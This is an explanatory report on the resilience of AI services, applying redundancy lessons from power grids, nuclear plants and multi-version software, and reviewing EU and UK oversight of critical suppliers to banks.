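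Regulators have since addressed more of the conditions that make a second loss likely. In 2020, the US energy regulator FERC approved stricter checks on protection systems, the devices that disconnect a faulty line (*Transmission Planning Reliability Standard TPL-001-5*). If one of these fails and has no backup, other devices must disconnect a larger area. FERC also strengthened the rules on planned maintenance and on major equipment, such as transformers, that can take a year or more to replace. Extreme heat and cold, which can disable many power stations while raising demand, remained a gap that a separate standard now addresses (Kang, *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, 2025).

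The N−1 rule costs money even when nothing breaks. Suppose three lines, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts, bring cheap power to a city that needs 2,400. The lines could carry all of it, but the rule limits them to 2,000, so a local power station has to supply the other 400. If its power costs $30 more per megawatt-hour, the rule costs the city $12,000 an hour. A fourth line would remove that cost but might be more expensive. Some fixes are much cheaper. TRC's *NERC Addresses Single Points of Failure in Protection Systems* reports NERC's view that the most cost-effective way to fix a weak protection system will often be to add a duplicate part.

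### The same rule for AI providers

Suppose *N* AI providers have equal capacity. If one fails, the remaining *N* − 1 must carry everyone's work, so normal use can be at most (*N* − 1)/*N* of their total capacity.

| Equal providers | Highest use that survives one loss | Spare capacity, compared with the work carried |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 11% |

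These limits apply to the busiest hour. If peak demand is one and a half times the average, three providers can use only 44% of their capacity on average.

Real providers differ in size, and the largest one determines how much headroom the others need. If it carries a share *s* of all work, the others carry 1 − *s* and must be able to take on *s* more. As a fraction of their own load, they need headroom of

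*s* / (1 − *s*)

To meet the N−1 rule, the other providers need enough spare capacity to take over the largest provider's work. That is 33% of their current work if the largest provider has a quarter of the total, and 100% if it has half. ChatGPT receives 56.6% of visits to the largest chatbot sites, so its rivals would need 130%, enough to more than double their traffic. Amazon receives 26% of cloud spending, so its rivals would need 35%. Visits and spending are only rough measures of computing work, but concentration makes the N−1 rule more expensive to meet.

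The spare capacity can do other work until it is needed. Some factories pay less for electricity because they agree to be cut off first in a shortage, and AI training could be paused in the same way. A lab that trains models on 30% of its chips and serves customers on the rest could serve about 43% more work by pausing its training, if the chips suit both jobs. But the pause would delay its next model, and the lab has little reason to accept that delay to serve a rival's customers unless someone pays it.

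The headroom formula assumes that all the work can move. This is nearly true in a grid, because megawatts are interchangeable and power automatically shifts to the remaining lines. AI work is harder to move. A different model may respond differently to a prompt that a hospital has spent months testing. Customers may have stored their files or a customized model with only one provider. Software tuned for Google's TPUs won't run on Nvidia chips without changes, so a lab can't use just any free machine.

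If the largest provider, with a share *s* of all work, fails and only a fraction *m* of its work can move, the other providers can use headroom of at most *ms*/(1 − *s*) of their current load. The remaining (1 − *m*)*s* of all work stops however much headroom they have. If *s* is 50% and *m* is 40%, they need 40% headroom instead of the 100% they would need if all the work could move, but 30% of all work still stops. It may then do more good to pay customers to prepare for a switch than to buy spare chips.

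Customers can switch sellers more easily if they can keep using the same model. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so a Claude customer can switch among the three. That helps if one seller's systems fail, but not if the model has a fault.

### Measuring how often duplicates fail together

Grid planners can apply the N−1 rule without estimating how likely a second failure is. Reactor designers need that estimate, because a reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, and losing all its cooling pumps or emergency generators could damage the core.

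The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures have a shared cause that disables every unit in the group, while the rest are independent. Here β corresponds to *c* in the earlier downtime example.

*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2021) gives common-cause failure rates based on the records of American nuclear plants. Across many kinds of equipment, about 2% of failure events in a pair of units disabled both, in data from 1997 to 2015. In 100 such events, 98 units fail alone and four fail in pairs, so β is about 4% (4 of 102 failed units). The proportion of events that disabled both units was twice as high in data from 1991 to 2005.

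In groups of three, about 1.4% of events disabled exactly two units and 0.5% disabled all three. In the beta-factor model, a shared cause always disables the whole group, so the model leaves out the two-unit events. The next table shows how much this matters if each unit has a 1% chance of failing when needed.

| Identical units | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a β of 4% | All fail, using the measured pattern |
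|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 10,000 |

A third unit adds more reliability than the beta-factor model implies, because many shared causes of failure leave one unit working. The same may be true of a third AI provider. A fourth unit adds much less, and even four units are far less reliable than they would be if they failed independently.

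Some components differ greatly from the average. When extreme conditions clogged the moving screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, 15% of failure events took out both screens in a pair. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the starting estimates for pumps and generators 40% to 70% below the general average, and those for strainers two to three times higher. Good manufacturing can't remove the risk that machines will fail together because they are exposed to the same water or weather.

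Shared failures have also become rarer. American plants recorded about 33 a year from 1997 to 2001 and about three a year from 2017 to 2020, including those in which some units were only degraded. Design problems were the most common cause, but better maintenance was the most common defence. Plants may therefore have achieved much of the improvement without buying different machines.

The 4% figure comes mainly from pumps, valves and generators that engineers have tested for decades, so AI providers shouldn't apply it to their own systems. They would need their own record of outages and causes, and a short record would give only a rough estimate. If four of 100 recorded outages were shared, the true fraction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

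### When a backup has to be different

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits how much reliability a plant owner can claim from duplicating equipment. Under ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), an owner can't normally claim that a single system fails less often than a cut-off, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 uses, however many duplicates it contains. An owner who needs greater reliability should consider adding a second system that works differently.

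Under the guidance, owners should also show, where reasonably practicable, that safety equipment and its parts don't come from the same sub-supplier. An AI lab that uses chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon would struggle to meet that standard, since TSMC packages chips for all three companies.

For some specific dangers, American rules require backup equipment that differs from the main equipment. Reactors need a backup in case the main shutdown system fails, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the backup to be "diverse from the reactor trip system". Around 1990, owners of boiling-water reactors wanted to use the same type of electronic trip unit in both systems, arguing that different units would cost a lot and add almost no safety. The NRC rejected their appeal, and in *Implementation of Alternate Rod Injection System (ARI) Diversity Requirements* (1991) it asked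 one owner to confirm that its plant complied.

The NRC has required a diverse backup for digital controls wherever a common failure could disable a safety function. Its *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* also lets applicants use risk estimates when assessing such failures. This is a sensible model for AI. A city that relies on an AI system to dispatch ambulances should have a different way to dispatch them, while a shop with an AI sales assistant can reasonably decide that the risk doesn't justify the expense of a backup.

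### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Two different systems that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together only once in a million uses if their failures were independent. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed applying this idea to software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task, and the system accepts the answer that most of the programs give.

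In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two universities on opposite sides of the United States wrote 27 programs, each of which used simulated radar signals to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

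Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed in about 0.07% of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared failures, so people made similar mistakes on the same hard parts even when they worked far apart.

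The experiment's data show a large benefit from N-version programming, though it is sometimes taken to mean that the method doesn't work. The average program failed 702 times in a million. By the paper's counts, a majority vote among three programs chosen at random would have failed about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

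Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop the method at UCLA, and several former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process. They argued that stricter development would have removed most of the shared faults. In their own experiment, six teams each used a different programming language, and the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

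*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not published a test of whether failures coincided. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programming teams less room to differ. The reply cites a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's. One of the critics took part in that study, which again found that failures were not independent. A majority vote among three programs cut the failure rate 30-fold, from about 0.6% to 0.02%.

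Knight and Leveson were therefore right about independence, though nobody had shown how much a stricter process would help. Testing can't measure this for the most critical software, as Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Aviation rules allow roughly one critical failure in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, so a long enough test is impractical.

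Engineers can also detect errors by comparing the outputs of different programs. Near Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red if their outputs differed. This works because stopping a train is usually safe. Two AI models could check a diagnosis in the same way, with a doctor reviewing cases where their answers differ, but this would miss mistakes that both models make.

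Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people have begun to experiment with them. But a single model may repeat the same mistake in every version, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes too.

### One model on three kinds of chip

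Running Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips gives Anthropic more capacity and some protection, but its engineers have to check every change on all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second was a wrong setting on Google's TPUs that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a flaw in Google's compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for TPUs. When Anthropic removed an earlier workaround that had been masking the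 flaw, the system sometimes dropped the most likely next word.

Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company didn't start investigating until late August, and it was still rolling out the last repairs in mid-September.

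Only two of the faults were specific to one kind of chip, and neither reached customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Using several kinds of chip therefore limited how far those faults spread but made them harder to diagnose. The servers kept running, so a system that switched to a backup only when a server stopped responding would never have switched. A provider that adds a new type of chip needs to pay for both the chips and continuous checks on the quality of answers.

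### Open-weight models as a standby

A customer can keep a copy of an open-weight model as a backup in case its usual provider fails. The developer can't withdraw the copy or take it offline by mistake, and the customer can choose where it runs. A backup running outside Memphis could have kept a customer operating during the September 2026 outages.

The main drawback is that open-weight models are less capable, though the gap is now fairly small. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The average gap in score is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and put the lag at 3.4 months in mid-2026, down from nearly ten in late 2024.

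Those averages may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Even so, an open model today can probably handle a task that a leading closed model handled well a year ago. A company that depends on abilities released last month has no open model to fall back on. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to gain ground in repetitive automation, which is also the work where a customer can most easily test a replacement.

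Running a model requires paying for machines, even if the model is free to download. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, about as much as five Nvidia B300 processors have, just to load the model. A customer therefore needs to reserve those processors before an outage begins, in a different cloud from the one its usual provider uses.

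Open weights also weaken containment. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. Nobody can switch such a model off remotely, so attackers can depend on it as much as customers who keep it as a backup. For most customers, this is a reason to choose an older or smaller model that is good enough for the job.

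A standby can also be smaller if it covers only essential work. A hospital might decide that a fifth of its AI requests, such as those that flag urgent scans, can't wait. It then needs standby capacity only for that fifth, and staff can handle the rest later or by hand. Grid operators make a similar choice when they cut off some customers after a second line fails. The hospital could also send the standby a small share of its ordinary requests every day, so that staff notice broken connections or bad answers before they have to rely on the standby.

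## Financial rules for suppliers that many banks share

Banks answer to a regulator for the equipment they run, as grid companies and reactor owners do. But much of banks' computing now runs on machines owned by cloud companies, which bank supervisors had no direct power to inspect until recently. Supervisors cannot easily break these companies up, and moving thousands of banks away from them would be slow and risky. The EU and the UK have instead given supervisors authority over the most important suppliers, while still requiring each bank to plan for losing one.

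### The EU's registers and list of critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most of the financial sector since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with outside suppliers of digital services and note which ones support critical or important functions. A function counts as critical or important if losing it would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or ability to comply with the law.

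Three European authorities, covering banking, insurance and markets, combine the registers to find suppliers that are critical to the whole financial system. DORA gives them four criteria:

- how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
- how important the firms that rely on it are
- how far those firms' critical functions depend on it, directly or through subcontractors
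- how hard it would be to replace

The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. It names 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, data-centre operators and telecoms companies, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Cloudflare was not on the list, although a fault there disrupted ChatGPT and many other services the same day. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) suggests that supervisors may be able to watch unlisted companies more closely by checking which subcontractors the listed ones use.

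Critical suppliers face yearly risk analyses and on-site inspections. The European authorities planned to begin with about 30 supervisors, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third-party providers*. That is fewer than two per company, though staff from national authorities also join the examinations.

A supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection risks a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for at most six months, or about half a percent of one year's revenue in total. A company with revenue of €100 billion would pay up to €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million overall. These fines enforce cooperation with the inspectors, but a supplier can still decline to follow their recommendations if it explains why. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to stop using the supplier.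 That would be hard to do with a cloud that thousands of firms rely on, because forcing them to leave could cause the kind of disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

### The British regime

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament created the legal powers in 2023. The Treasury named the first four "critical third parties" in July 2026: the British or European arms of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, and Oracle. The first oversight came five years after the warning, but later additions should be quicker, since the whole process for a new supplier takes around six months according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

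| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the suppliers | Three European supervisory authorities | The Treasury, usually on a regulator's recommendation |
| First designations | 19, in November 2025 | Four, in July 2026 |
| Main test | The four criteria above | Whether a failure could threaten financial stability or confidence |
| Main sanctions | Daily fines, then orders to firms to leave | Public censure, or limits on serving financial firms |

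In both systems, banks remain responsible for their choice of suppliers. British oversight covers only the supplier services that matter to the financial system as a whole, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

### Whether the rules cover AI developers

Neither the first EU list nor the British one includes OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing AI models. Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The four British designations may cover some AI services that these cloud providers sell, if regulators judge the services important enough to the financial system.

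Developers could still fall under DORA. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that the regulation's definition of a supplier includes companies that provide software or data analytics. A bank that buys access to Claude directly from Anthropic would therefore normally put Anthropic in its register, and the authorities could later designate the company as critical. If the bank buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, its contract is with Amazon, and Anthropic is a subcontractor. If it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, it may have no supplier to record. If many banks ran the same model this way, their registers might not show that they shared it.

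Oversight of suppliers also focuses on whether the service keeps running, so a model that wrongly rejects the same borrowers at every bank could still pass. Banks have separate duties to check the models they use. However, in a survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 54% of respondents had difficulty applying those checks to models from outside vendors (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

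A developer can be widely used without being critical. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of the financial companies it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Many of those companies use more than one developer, and some may use the models only to summarise documents. To judge whether a developer is critical, regulators would need to know how many payment, lending or trading systems would stop if it failed. Usage is growing quickly, so they should probably collect this information before too many systems depend on one developer.

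### What regulators measure

In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. The total number of these systems also rose, so the number from outside suppliers must have grown by more than half among the firms that answered. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they had built. The survey's main figures cover outside suppliers as a whole, so they don't show whether firms depend on a few suppliers or many.

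In the 2024 survey, the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18% in 2022, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). This older figure gives a rough idea of concentration. The board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposes dozens of indicators. The table lists four of the most useful, with a gap that each one leaves.

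| Indicator | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| Share of AI applications from outside suppliers | Whether firms use the same suppliers |
| Number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier or closely connected ones | Faults shared by models from unconnected suppliers |
| Time and cost of switching | Whether the new supplier has room for everyone |
| Share of financial assets held by firms whose critical operations rely on outside AI | Whether those firms would fail together |

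The board also suggests counting how many firms rely on each widely used model or training dataset, which would help show how many firms a shared fault could affect. It found no direct measure of whether AI makes traders act alike, a risk that researchers have studied in simulated markets.

Fewer than half of the authorities surveyed collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Authorities that collect data once a year might not have learned of Anthropic's dependence on Memphis until well after the September outages.

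Regulators could improve these indicators by combining them with records of failures. Banks in the EU must already report major technology incidents. If supervisors matched those reports to the suppliers in the registers, they could estimate what fraction of two AI services' downtime has a shared cause, which would be more useful than a count of suppliers even if the estimate were rough.

Other authorities gave similar warnings in November 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that advances in AI were tying the financial system more closely together through common technologies and providers. Research from the European Central Bank found that AI could expose institutions to shared risks even if they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The research also called for better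 data and stronger oversight of critical providers.

Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge* the same month. It distinguishes reliance on the same supplier from the risk that different systems fail in the same way because their data, design or decision rules are similar. Cueto (2026) reports in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* that the researchers interviewed 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich executives. The report is therefore better evidence of an insurer's concerns than of how often AI systems fail together.

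Cueto's most original idea is to treat insurance as a warning signal. If insurers raise premiums, lower coverage limits or exclude AI losses, they may have concluded that many customers could claim at once. In August 2026, insurers were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies applied to AI and adding few exclusions, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites. That is mildly reassuring, but insurers have little experience of large AI failures and could be underestimating the risk.

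### Exit plans and a real withdrawal

DORA requires a firm that uses an outside supplier for a critical or important function to have an exit plan. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without interrupting its business, and must test the plan and review it regularly. The contract must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. Separate rules require yearly tests of important systems and, for the largest firms, a simulated attack on live systems at least every three years.

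Banks need to prepare separately for a supplier's outage and for leaving that supplier permanently. An exit plan that takes months doesn't help in an outage like the one at AWS, which lasted less than 15 hours, and a backup that works for an afternoon may be too small or too expensive to use permanently.

Backup plans that would each work alone can also fail when many banks use them at once. Suppose ten banks each run 10 units of AI work on the same provider, and all name the same alternative, which has 20 units to spare. Each bank's plan passes when tested alone. But if the first provider closes, the banks need 100 units and only 20 are available, so 80% of their AI work stops. Firms are asked to name an alternative supplier for important services in the EU's registers, so supervisors could combine the plans to see where firms are relying on the same alternative. Supervisors would also have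 to ask those suppliers how much capacity they can promise.

The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 came close to a real test. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products immediately, but gave the Defense Department and other agencies that relied on them more heavily six months. The State Department began moving its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model within days. The military had built Claude into classified systems and was still using it when the war with Iran began on 28 February.

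On 26 March a federal judge in California suspended the order while Anthropic's lawsuit continued, though a separate Pentagon ruling that the company was a supply-chain risk remained in force after an early challenge in April. The case can't establish whether six months was enough, but it suggests that the time needed depends more on how deeply a customer has built a model into its work than on the model itself. A bank could replace a general chatbot quickly, but would need much longer to replace a model that its staff had spent a year connecting to payment records.

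This was also an easy withdrawal, because the customer chose to leave and the supplier was willing to keep serving it. A European bank would be in a worse position if the US government ordered an American developer to stop serving it. The transition period in the bank's contract might not help, since the developer would have to obey the order. A tested open-weight model on machines outside American control would protect the bank much better.

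### Competition law, easier switching and public computing

Some critics want to reduce dependence on large suppliers instead of supervising it. In *Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls for effective antitrust law and rules requiring services to work with each other.

Breaking up the largest cloud would reduce the spare capacity needed to survive the loss of any one provider. By the earlier N−1 formula, Amazon's rivals need spare capacity equal to 35% of their own load. If a court split Amazon's cloud into two equal companies, Microsoft would become the largest provider and the requirement would fall to about 23%. But the two new companies would start with the same software, so for years they could share a flaw like the one that caused the AWS outage. Both would still depend on TSMC for AI chips.

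Competition cases also take too long to help a bank that needs a second supplier. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law, and in September 2025 declined to make it sell its Chrome browser.

Rules that make switching easier could help sooner. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets cloud customers leave on two months' notice and bans switching fees from January 2027. According to Wraight, the trade association techUK, whose members include the large American cloud providers, argues that British finance can have control and choice without owning its technology. The association has an interest in that conclusion, but it is right that owning a data centre doesn't make a bank's software easier to move.

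Easier switching helps little unless other providers have spare capacity. In the earlier example of a provider with half of all AI work, letting customers move 80% of that work instead of 40% would cut the work that stops from 30% of the total to 10%, but the other providers would need twice as much spare capacity. A flaw in a common standard could also affect everyone who uses it, and switching between models doesn't protect customers from mistakes that both models make.

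Public computing can add capacity that no private supplier can withdraw. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public research computer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. This is about 2% of the capacity of Colossus 1, so it could not take over from a large AI company, but it could support essential services. If one copy of the open-weight Kimi K3 needs about 20 of these chips, a tenth of the machine could run 27 copies. Researchers would have to give up that tenth or agree to pause their work in an emergency. The government would also have to keep the software ready and arrange secure access for hospitals or banks beforehand. The reserve would still rely on Nvidia's designs and TSMC's plants, and putting it all in one building would create another single site to protect.
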